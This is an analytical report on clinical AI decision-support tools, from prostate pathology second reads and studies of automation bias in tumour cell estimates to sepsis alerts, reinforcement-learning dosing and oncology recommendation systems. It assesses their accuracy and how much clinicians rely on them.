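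The second-read rules flagged 142 of the 386 cases in phase 3 for review, and pathologists chose to review 16 more. The final report differed from the first in 21 cases (5.4% of the 386), so most reviews left the pathologist's diagnosis and grade unchanged. The grade changed in 19 of the 21 cases, rising in 12 and falling in 7. In the other two, the diagnosis changed from benign to low-grade cancer in one case and to an uncertain finding in the other.

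Local panels of specialists judged that 5 of the 21 changes could have affected care. The patient with newly diagnosed cancer went onto active surveillance, or regular monitoring instead of immediate treatment. The patient with the uncertain finding became a candidate for an earlier repeat biopsy. Two higher grades made treatment more likely, and one lower grade made surveillance an option, though that patient chose treatment.

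In the case of the newly diagnosed cancer, the pathologist had seen the spot before the AI flagged it. They thought it was probably benign and had considered ordering immunohistochemistry, but they knew the AI would come next and waited to see whether it would flag the spot. A first read is therefore not quite the same as working without AI, because the pathologist may leave some checking for later.

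Concurrent reading took less laboratory work. The table compares phase 4 with phase 1.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with immunohistochemistry, without AI | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with immunohistochemistry, with AI | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Change in average turnaround, adjusted for diagnosis | −30.1 hours | +6.4 hours | −28.9 hours |

The drop in immunohistochemistry use was statistically significant at every site, but the drop in turnaround time was significant only at site A, which had the most cases and the best-integrated software. Site B already had a second pathologist report every case before the weekly treatment meeting, which may have determined turnaround time there. Since the study compared an earlier period with a later one, other changes could have contributed to the drops. At site C, two of the four pathologists in phase 4 had not taken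 part in phase 1.

Pathologists did not seem to expect the drop in tests. Only one of the eight who answered the final survey agreed that AI might reduce requests for immunohistochemistry. Skipping the test is a saving if the AI is right, but it also removes the check that could expose a wrong output. The study has no independent diagnosis for comparison, so it cannot show how often a wrong output led pathologists to skip the test.

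In *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) report on CONFIDENT P, a smaller Dutch trial of the same software. The trial assigned 82 patients to one of two groups, alternating every two weeks. In the control group, pathologists had immunohistochemical staining for every slide. In the AI group, they still had it for every slide that looked negative, where a missed cancer was most likely, but otherwise ordered it only when needed. Counted by patient, use of the stain per detected cancer was 45% lower in the AI group.

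The AI does not account for all of the saving, because pathologists in the AI group could also choose to go without the stain, and those in the other group could not. A third group that ordered stains as needed without AI would have separated the two effects.

### What a changed grade proves

When a pathologist changes a grade after seeing the AI's output, the change could be a correction, a new mistake, or a switch between two defensible readings. In phase 3 of Articulate Pro, the software and the pathologist gave the same highest grade in 167 of 281 malignant cases, about the agreement one might expect between two general pathologists.

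The 19 changed grades suggest that pathologists did more than copy the software.

| Final grade | Cases |
|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 9 |
| Between the pathologist's first grade and the AI's | 4 |
| Past the AI's grade, in the same direction | 3 |
| Moved away from the AI's grade | 2 |
| Changed although the AI had agreed with the first grade | 1 |

In two cases, the pathologist first chose grade 3, the AI suggested 4, and the final report gave 2. The AI's main contribution may have been to prompt a second opinion, which could have changed some grades without any software. To measure what the AI added, researchers would need to send a similar number of randomly chosen cases for a second opinion. The colleague giving the second opinion could see the first pathologist's view and the AI's output, so it was not an independent test of either.

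A Dutch study in daily practice found more frequent changes. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026), three specialists at two hospitals assessed biopsies from 130 patients without AI and then with it. The grade differed in 30 of the 182 biopsy entries with tumour (16.5%), by one step in 24 and by two in 6. Eleven of the differences were between grades 1 and 2, which can matter for treatment. The rate is not directly comparable with the one from Articulate Pro, because that study counted only the highest grade in each patient's case.

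The two studies also used opposite reference standards. When Browning and colleagues calculated the AI's accuracy at detecting cancer, they treated the final diagnosis, made with the AI's help, as correct. The Dutch researchers treated the pathologist's unaided reading as correct, so any change made with the AI counted as an error, yet they conclude that AI may make patient management more accurate. Neither standard can show whether the AI improved diagnoses, because each assumes in advance which reading is correct.

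Both Dutch studies found that AI made pathologists more confident. In CONFIDENT P, pathologists reported being confident or highly confident in 80% of diagnoses with AI and 56% without. Greater confidence is useful when the diagnosis is right, but if it rises just as much when the AI is wrong, pathologists lose a reason to order another test. Only experiments that include known AI errors can show whether this happens.

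Better standards exist, but they take time or extra work. A panel could grade the slides without seeing the AI's output, though its grade would still be an opinion. Researchers can also compare the biopsy grade with the grade of the whole prostate in patients who have surgery. Browning and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two matched more often when pathologists had used Paige Prostate, which is better evidence of improvement than a changed grade alone. This comparison leaves out patients who never have surgery, including most of those on surveillance.

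### Trusting a clean result

The pathologists in Articulate Pro ranked the AI as most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing. One called it "reassuring if benign". All eight who answered the survey agreed that the AI did not generally miss suspicious areas. Under the FDA's much more cautious terms for Galen Second Read, pathologists should not use its output to rule out cancer.

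In phase 3, a clean result from the AI was less reliable than the survey answers imply. The AI flagged nothing in 54 cases, but the final report recorded a suspicious or cancerous finding in 11 of them. The negative predictive value was 77% at site A and 83% at site B. Nine of the 11 misses were *atypical small acinar proliferation*, a small group of glands that looks suspicious but does not justify a diagnosis of cancer. The other two were cancers, so the AI missed a cancer in one of every 27 cases it did not flag.

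Pathologists disagree about this uncertain category, so some of the nine cases may not have been errors by the AI. All nine still matter to patients, because the label can lead to closer monitoring or another biopsy. A pathologist who accepted the clean result without looking further would have given those patients a benign diagnosis.

This is partly because most patients in the study had cancer. To see how much this matters, suppose two hospitals each test 1,000 patients with software that has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 77%.

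| | 70% have cancer | 30% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 700 | 300 |
| Cancers with a clean result | 21 | 9 |
| Benign cases with a clean result | 231 | 539 |
| Wrong clean results | 21 of 252, or 1 in 12 | 9 of 548, or 1 in 61 |

The same software is five times as likely to give false reassurance at the first hospital as at the second. Pathologists who learned to trust its clean results at the second hospital would trust them too much if they moved to the first.

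The difference also helps explain why earlier tests gave better figures. *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* reports a negative predictive value of 99.2% for Paige Prostate, but it counted individual cores, about three-quarters of which were benign. In *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, which used extra laboratory tests to help establish the correct diagnoses, the software missed no patient with cancer.

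Articulate Pro's own figures improved in phase 4, when pathologists could see the AI's output from the start. Site A's negative predictive value rose from 77% to 97%, and all six misses across the three sites were in the uncertain category. The rise could be due to chance or a different mix of patients. Browning and colleagues also suggest that pathologists in phase 3 may have looked unusually hard for anything the AI might find and so reported more uncertain findings.

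Over-reliance would produce the same improvement, because the researchers treated the final diagnosis as the truth. At the invented hospital where 70% of patients have cancer, suppose pathologists catch all 21 cancers that the AI missed. The measured negative predictive value is then 231 out of 252, or 92%. If they instead accept 15 of the AI's wrong results, those 15 patients get a final diagnosis of benign, and the researchers count the AI as right about them. The measured value rises to 246 out of 252, or 98%, although the software is no better and 15 patients have an undetected cancer.

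Trusting the AI's clean result can still be better than having no software. If a pathologist working alone missed 10% of the 700 cancers, 70 patients would go undiagnosed, compared with 21 for the AI. A full reading by the pathologist followed by the AI would do better than either alone. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would miss only 3% of the 70 cancers the pathologist missed, leaving about two undetected.

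The software's errors and the pathologists' are probably related, since a tiny or unusual cancer is hard for both to detect. When the FDA reviewed Galen, the software flagged 97% of positive slides in the repeat-scan test, but only 81% of positive cases in a study of patients whom pathologists had first called benign. At that rate, it would miss about 13 of the 70. A flag also helps only if the pathologist accepts it. In another Galen study, 12 pathologists called a positive slide benign 113 times and corrected 41 of those readings after the software's review. They also changed 36 of 1,027 correct benign readings to wrong ones.

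Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on every slide, whatever the AI shows. This practice protects patients from the AI's false negatives, but it limits how much time the software can save. In CONFIDENT P, the median reading time was 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

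## How wrong output changes a pathologist's judgment

Experiments can measure how often AI misleads pathologists if each pathologist reads slides whose correct diagnosis is known, both with and without AI. The English hospital study of Paige Prostate could not measure this because it had no independent diagnosis to check the pathologists' readings against.

### Counting tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues ran such an experiment online with 25 pathologists, two residents and one other laboratory professional. They checked everyone's credentials, and more than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. For an earlier experiment on prostate grading, reported in *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues recruited participants through an open Facebook group without checking their credentials, as the magazine CAP Today pointed out.

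The participants estimated *tumour cell percentage*, the share of all cells in a piece of tissue that are cancerous. Counting every cell would take too long, and estimating by eye is difficult, partly because tumour cells are often larger than the cells around them and so make up a larger share of the image than of the cells.

The experiment had four steps:

1. After a short training session, each participant estimated the percentage in 20 image patches of breast and bowel cancer without AI.
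2. Two weeks later, they estimated it again in the same patches with an AI estimate on the screen. They could also switch on coloured dots that marked the cells the AI had detected.
3. In each round, ten of the patches came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three-quarters of the time, although participants could still answer once the countdown ended.
4. After every estimate, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

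The AI was a working neural network, and Rosbach and colleagues did not make up its errors. They had trained it on only one of the three image collections that supplied the patches. It was very accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the others.

Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% to decide whether an estimate was right or wrong, because direct DNA sequencing requires that share of tumour cells. Laboratories sequence tumour DNA to look for mutations that help doctors choose a drug, and normal cells in the sample dilute that DNA. If 20% of the cells are cancerous and each has a mutation in one of its two copies of a gene, only 10% of the copies in the sample carry the mutation, and the test may miss it. Overestimating the percentage of tumour cells is usually more harmful than underestimating it, because the pathologist may send off an unsuitable sample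 and the patient's doctor may trust a false negative result.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. An estimate of 30% would therefore be correct for a patch that was 80% tumour but wrong for one that was 24%.

### Better estimates, worse decisions

With AI, the average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0, a statistically significant improvement. But participants also switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, and more of these switches were harmful (38) than helpful (29).

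An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a pathologist moves halfway towards the AI's figure on two patches.

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| True percentage | 60 | 28 |
| First estimate | 85 | 30 |
| AI's estimate | 65 | 18 |
| Final estimate | 75 | 24 |
| Error, before and after | 25, then 15 | 2, then 4 |

The average error falls from 13.5 points to 9.5, but the large improvement on patch A changes no decision because both estimates are far above the 25% threshold. The small change on patch B moves the estimate across the threshold, so the laboratory may reject a usable sample.

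Many of the real harmful switches led to larger errors. The final estimates in those 38 cases were 23.6 points from the truth on average.

The 67 switches don't include cases in which someone moved from the AI's side of the threshold to the other, so the difference of nine between harmful and helpful switches is not a full count of how many decisions got worse.

### How much the AI caused

All participants assessed the patches first without AI and then with it, and nobody repeated the assessment without it. Some of the 38 harmful switches may therefore be ordinary variation between two readings of the same patch. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later, and if the AI's estimate was also below 25%, this would look like a switch to its answer. Counting how often participants who had first agreed with the AI later crossed the 25% threshold to disagree with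 it would give a rough idea of this variation. Rosbach and colleagues have published the participants' estimates, so others could make this count.

Practice could also have improved the results of the second round. Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* and suggested randomising the order in future.

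The order also affects the evidence for anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each final estimate from the person's first estimate and the AI's. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, which they interpret as a moderate anchoring effect. But the AI's estimate could have a positive weight even if nobody had looked at it, because both it and a fresh look at the patch tend to be close to the truth. If the person's two readings and the AI's estimate are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the model gives the AI's estimate a weight of

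V / (2V + E)

where V is the variance of the true percentages across patches and E is the variance of the errors. With a standard deviation of 25 points for the true percentages and 15 for the errors, the weight is 625 / (1,250 + 225), or 0.42, with no influence from the AI at all.

The AI probably had some influence. In this example the first estimate would also have a weight of 0.42, so the two weights would add up to only 0.84. In the experiment they add up to 0.99, which fits real averaging much better. The fall in the average error also suggests that people used the AI's figures. But we can't tell from the experiment how strong the influence was, and 0.44 may be too high.

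Rosbach and colleagues also split the estimates by whether the AI had been closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that participants could partly tell good advice from bad, but the split exaggerates their skill because it puts many of their worst first estimates in the group where the AI was closer, and a second look would have improved many of those even without the AI.

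The reported 7% rate of harmful switches is 38 out of all 560 aided assessments, including those where the AI was right. Every participant saw the same AI estimate for a given patch, so each patch where the estimate was on the wrong side of the threshold allowed at most 28 harmful switches. If there were five such patches, participants made at least 27% of the possible harmful switches (38 of 140). If there were ten, they made at least 14%.

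### Wrong output in liver and lung diagnosis

Two other experiments randomised the order of aided and unaided readings, so practice is less of a problem. In Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues' *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (2020), 11 pathologists at Stanford classified 80 slides as one of the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction matters because a liver transplant is a standard treatment for one but often unsuitable for the other. Each pathologist read every slide once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart.

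Overall, AI made no clear difference to the pathologists' accuracy, which was 89.8% without it and 91.4% with it. The AI alone was right 84.2% of the time. But correct AI output multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, while wrong output cut them to a quarter. A pathologist who would be right 80% of the time unaided would therefore be right about 94% of the time with correct output and 50% with wrong output.

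The effect seems to have been larger on difficult slides. On grade 3 tumours, whose cells look least like the tissue they came from, the pathologists were right 76% of the time unaided. With AI, they were right 94.7% of the time when its output was correct and 31.0% when it was wrong. On easier tumours, they were right 91.7% of the time unaided and 65.4% with wrong output. These drops probably overstate the effect of wrong output, because the unaided figures include all slides in each group, and the slides that mislead an AI are likely to be harder for people too. The odds ratios avoid this problem by comparing aided and unaided readings of slides on which the AI erred.

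The pathologists also chose which part of the slide to send to the AI, which complicates both measures. A pathologist who picked a misleading area might have made the wrong diagnosis from it even without the AI, and the AI would have made the same mistake for the same reason.

In a newer trial, the AI was wrong much less often. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The tasks included deciding during an operation whether tissue was cancerous and working out where a tumour in the lung had spread from. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and all eight improved.

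The AI was wrong on 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists, so only 120 of the 5,264 aided readings involved wrong output. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong output. Guo, Zhang and colleagues describe this as adopting the AI's error 77.5% of the time, but in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 readings were right without AI and wrong with it.

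Those 12 are 0.2% of all aided readings, but they are a large share of the readings in which the AI could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. At most 39 of the 120 readings can have been right without AI, so the pathologists changed to a wrong answer in at least three in ten of those that were right. When the AI was right, they went from a right unaided reading to a wrong aided one only about 20 times in more than 4,000. Ordinary variation between readings is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 12, although it would be greater on hard cases.

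Under-reliance was much more common in this trial. The final diagnosis was wrong about 340 times when the AI had been right. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given an accuracy of 97.7%, six percentage points higher than the pathologists achieved with its help. The same policy would have been a poor one in Kiani and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was less accurate than the people using it.

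### Time pressure

In the tumour-cell experiment, harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown, but they were more severe with it. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

This difference of 8.4 points may well be due to chance. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) did not test it in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, because there were so few cases. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a standard error of about 6 points, so a difference of this size is not unusual. They also found that people moved further towards the AI in the harmful switches under the countdown (0.65 of the way, compared with 0.58 without it), but this gap is also small for so few cases.

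There is better evidence that people relied more on the AI overall when they had less time. Across all patches, the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. But hurried first estimates are less accurate, so more of the later movement towards the AI may be people correcting their own errors. Relying more on the AI was also not necessarily a mistake. Without AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 points to 15.3, while with AI the error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2. The AI may have made up for some of what people missed in their hurry, though the experiment was too small to confirm this.

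Pathologists in a laboratory rarely have a time limit for each image. Their time pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, so they can spend longer on a difficult slide and less on an easy one. Their attention may also fade over a long day, which a test on 20 patches cannot reproduce.

### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants moved less towards the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and the weight of advice, which measures this movement, fell by 0.06 with each higher band. Only two people were in the lowest band, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

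Kiani and colleagues found that wrong output reduced accuracy at all levels of experience, even among specialists who had diagnosed these liver cancers for years. In the lung trial, AI raised accuracy by 12.5 points for the four junior pathologists and by 4.4 points for the four senior ones. Juniors gain more from good advice because they make more mistakes without it.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at which pathologists follow wrong output. Eight pathologists in France read 115 biopsies, most of them from the larynx, with and without AI. The AI classified each slide as normal, one of two grades of precancerous change, or invasive cancer, and showed a confidence score. Among 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, the pathologists found the cancer in about 258 without AI and 277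 with it.

In five readings, however, a pathologist who had found the cancer unaided missed it after the AI gave a wrong answer. The AI's confidence was low each time. Two less experienced pathologists accepted badly wrong answers of normal tissue or low-grade change. One specialist accepted an answer of high-grade change, a less dangerous mistake, and another rejected the AI's answer of low-grade change and chose high-grade. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that less experienced pathologists are more easily misled. That is plausible, but five readings are very little evidence. Pathologists more often made the opposite error of rejecting a correct answer. In 15 readings, the AI correctly identified invasive cancer but the pathologist chose high-grade change. The AI's confidence was high in 12 of these.

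The link between pathologists' confidence and their reliance on AI is harder to interpret. In the tumour-cell experiment, people who were more confident without AI relied on it slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on the five-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance, but those who were more confident when using AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that reassurance from the AI may lead people to rely on it more. But participants rated their confidence only after answering, so they may have felt more confident because their answer was close to the AI's.

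### When the AI repeats a pathologist's mistake

In all the harmful switches, the pathologist's first judgment was correct. AI can also reinforce a wrong first judgment by making the same mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) call this *false confirmation* in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* and treat it as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

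They looked for it in the same 28 experts' estimates. For this analysis, they counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than 5 points from the truth, and kept only cases where both the first and the final estimates were wrong. They then compared two groups:

- In 78 cases, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the person's first estimate and was wrong in the same direction.
- In 139 cases, the AI's estimate was more than 15 points from the first estimate.

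| | AI close to the first estimate | AI far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

People seem to have given the AI more weight when it repeated their mistake, and they were more confident in the wrong answer that followed. Their added confidence makes sense, because agreement between two independent sources is usually a sign that they are right. But a pathologist can't tell from the agreement alone whether both have made the same error.

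The weights are less convincing. It is hard to tell statistically which of two estimates a person followed when the two are always within 15 points of each other. Rosbach and colleagues' other measure of reliance, the average share of the distance moved, differed much less between the groups (0.55 and 0.49). The researchers also selected the groups differently. The first includes only people whose final estimate was still wrong in the same direction, so it leaves out anyone who corrected the mistake after seeing the AI agree with it.

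Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen false confirmation, but concluded that it had the opposite effect. Their evidence is that each extra point between a person's first estimate and the AI's left the final estimate 0.65 points further from the AI's without time pressure, and 0.56 points further with it. But the same figures would result if people always moved 35% of the way towards the AI's estimate without time pressure and 44% with it, whether or not the AI agreed with them. The difference may therefore show only that people relied more on the AI when they were in a hurry.

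The 81 lung readings that were wrong both with and without AI may include cases of false confirmation. An experiment could test for this by taking pathologists who had just made a wrong diagnosis and showing a random half of them the same wrong answer from an AI. All of them could then order another stain or ask a colleague. If those who saw the AI's answer asked for fewer checks and corrected fewer mistakes than the rest, the AI's answer would be the cause.

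## How AI systems advise on treatment

A pathologist who doubts the software's output can order another stain, but no test can show a doctor how a patient would have done on a different drug. If a drug works, another might have worked sooner, and if it fails, the alternatives might have failed too.

Courts have a milder version of this problem. If police arrest someone after release, the court at least knows that detention would have prevented the arrest. But a patient's death after treatment does not show that the treatment was wrong, because the patient might have died on any other treatment.

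Two doctors can disagree about treatment without either being wrong. They may choose different antibiotics for the same infection, both within the guidelines, and the best choice also depends on the patient's priorities. Most error rates for treatment software therefore count disagreements with doctors or breaches of clear safety rules, and don't measure how many recommendations were bad.

### Alerts: the Epic sepsis model

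In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients do better with early treatment, so many hospitals use software to watch for it. The most widespread program in the United States comes from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records. It works in four steps:

1. Every 15 minutes, the model reads the patient's latest data, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and nurses' assessments.
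2. It turns them into a risk score from 0 to 100.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.
4. The clinician examines the patient and decides whether to order blood tests, fluids and antibiotics.

The alert recommends a closer look and leaves the choice of drug to the clinician.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of them and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76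 to 0.83. One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. If the score rises because a doctor has already started antibiotics, it looks accurate in the records without giving the doctor new information.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

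| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case caught within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version of the sepsis model beat the old one at every site, but most of its alerts are still false. Among 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 would have sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them and miss 16, and it would also flag about 163 patients without sepsis. The model's AUC is highest at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its flags are correct there than at Oregon, because sepsis is less common among MetroHealth patients.

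The last row of the table makes the 60% look better than it is. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if a basic blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases and 54% of Emory's.

To check an alert, the clinician has to see the patient and order tests. Blood cultures can take a day or more, and patients often can't wait that long for antibiotics. Treating every flagged patient gives many of them unnecessary drugs. Frequent false alarms are also a problem, because a clinician who has answered 20 of them may be slow to answer the next alert. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse screen flagged patients first.

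Even the count of false alarms is uncertain, because an alert can change the outcome it predicts. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had organ damage and a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may therefore seem correct if it prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and it will seem false if it leads to early antibiotics that prevent organ damage. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

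A poor predictor can still help patients. In 2022 Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised trial of the first version in MetroHealth's emergency department. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the model together with the staff who responded to its alerts, so it doesn't show that the model would help in a hospital where nobody is free to respond.

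### A policy learned from records: the AI Clinician

Doctors treating sepsis must decide how much fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Experts disagree about the balance. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described a research system they built to recommend doses. They used *reinforcement learning*, a method for finding the sequence of actions that leads to the best final result, and applied it to the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions.

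A *state* is a summary of the patient's condition. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour blocks, described each block with 48 measurements, and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients. An *action* is one of 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. The *reward* at the end is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

From the records, the researchers estimated how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action. The value of an action is then

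value of action = 0.99 × sum of (chance of each next state × value of that state)

with the reward taking the place of the next state's value when the stay ends. The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose a patient can move to a stable state worth 60 or an unstable one worth −20. If a high dose leads to the stable state 70% of the time, its value is 0.99 × (42 − 6), or about 36. If a low dose does so 50% of the time, its value is 0.99 × (30 − 10), or about 20, and the system recommends the high dose. The doctor sees a recommended dose of each treatment for the next four hours.

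This works only if the patients who received each dose were otherwise alike, and they rarely are, because doctors give sicker patients higher doses. In the invented records below, a high dose lowers the death rate for everyone.

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 died (33%) | 18 of 100 died (18%) |

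A system that can't tell the two groups apart will learn from the bottom row that high doses kill, and will recommend low doses for the people who most need high ones. Sorting patients into 750 states is meant to prevent this, but it works only to the extent that the 48 measurements reflect what the doctors were reacting to. If a doctor raised the dose because the patient's skin looked mottled, and nobody recorded that, patients in the same state still differ in a way that affected their dose.

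Patients' wishes can distort the records in a similar way. Someone who has refused intensive treatment will receive low doses and probably die, which makes low doses look worse than they are. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been withdrawn. The system's reward also depends only on survival, so it can't account for what a patient might be willing to risk or endure to survive.

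When the researchers tested the system on records from other hospitals, it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid on average than the doctors had given. Deaths were least common among patients whose doses were closest to those recommended. This is weaker evidence for the system than it seems, because doctors and the software may agree more often on patients who are easy to treat.

It is even harder to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the system throughout treatment. If a doctor's choice matches the recommendation 30% of the time, it will match five times in a row for about one patient in 400, or about 40 of 17,000 patients. Gottesman, Johansson, Komorowski and colleagues warned about such small effective samples in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019).

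Nobody can therefore say how often the AI Clinician is wrong, but researchers can count how often its advice is plainly dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues did this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), using four kinds of hazardous dosing, such as too little vasopressor for a patient with very low blood pressure. The system recommended three of the four less often than doctors had given them, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. A doctor at the bedside can also check for hazardous doses and watch how blood pressure responds over the next hours, but neither check shows which of two reasonable doses is better.

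### Recommendations taught by experts: Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Doctors at the centre trained the software on cases for which they had chosen the treatment, rather than on the outcomes of past patients, and many of those cases were invented. When an oncologist entered a patient's details, the software listed treatments as recommended, for consideration or not recommended, with links to published evidence.

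In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous year. According to the slides, customers and medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from IBM's cancer software. The slides attributed much of the problem to the software's training, which used only a small number of invented patients for each cancer and relied on the preferences of a few specialists. In the best-known example, the software suggested a combination including bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a prominent warning against use in patients with serious bleeding.

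Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this recommendation came from a test with a hypothetical patient. STAT did not report any harm to patients. The episode is good evidence that the software gave dangerous advice and that people inside IBM knew it, but it doesn't show how often the software did so.

Studies of agreement were much more favourable. At a hospital in Bengaluru, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared the software's output for 638 breast cancer patients with the choices of a panel of doctors, and found agreement in 93% of cases. A case counted as agreement if the panel's choice was in either of the software's top two categories. High agreement is easy to achieve when the list includes several acceptable treatments. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the panel's choice was the best one, or how dangerous the software's advice was in the other 7% of cases.

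An oncologist could catch the bevacizumab error by reading the drug's label. A recommendation that puts the second-best treatment first is harder to catch, because the oncologist would need trial results for similar patients, which sometimes don't exist.

### Comments on a clinician's plan: Penda Health

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, treat a wide variety of conditions. An earlier rule-based system struggled with that variety. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses a large language model to comment on patient visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the first version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Clinicians who don't know they are wrong have little reason to ask, and Penda wanted more clinicians to use the tool.

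The second version, from January 2025, automatically sends the clinician's notes to the model at set points, such as after the diagnosis or the treatment plan. The model rates them green if it has no concerns, yellow with a comment that the clinician may ignore, or red with a warning that the clinician must open before continuing. Because the clinician writes a diagnosis and plan before seeing comments on them, this process is close to a second read. It also limits interruptions, since a green rating requires no response.

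Penda and OpenAI tested an AI tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, comparing clinicians with and without it over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who read the notes from a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These are relative reductions, so if 30 visits in 100 had a treatment error without the tool, about 26 would have one with it.

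The reviewers saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. A comment such as "no allergy history recorded" can lead to a better note without changing the treatment. About 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

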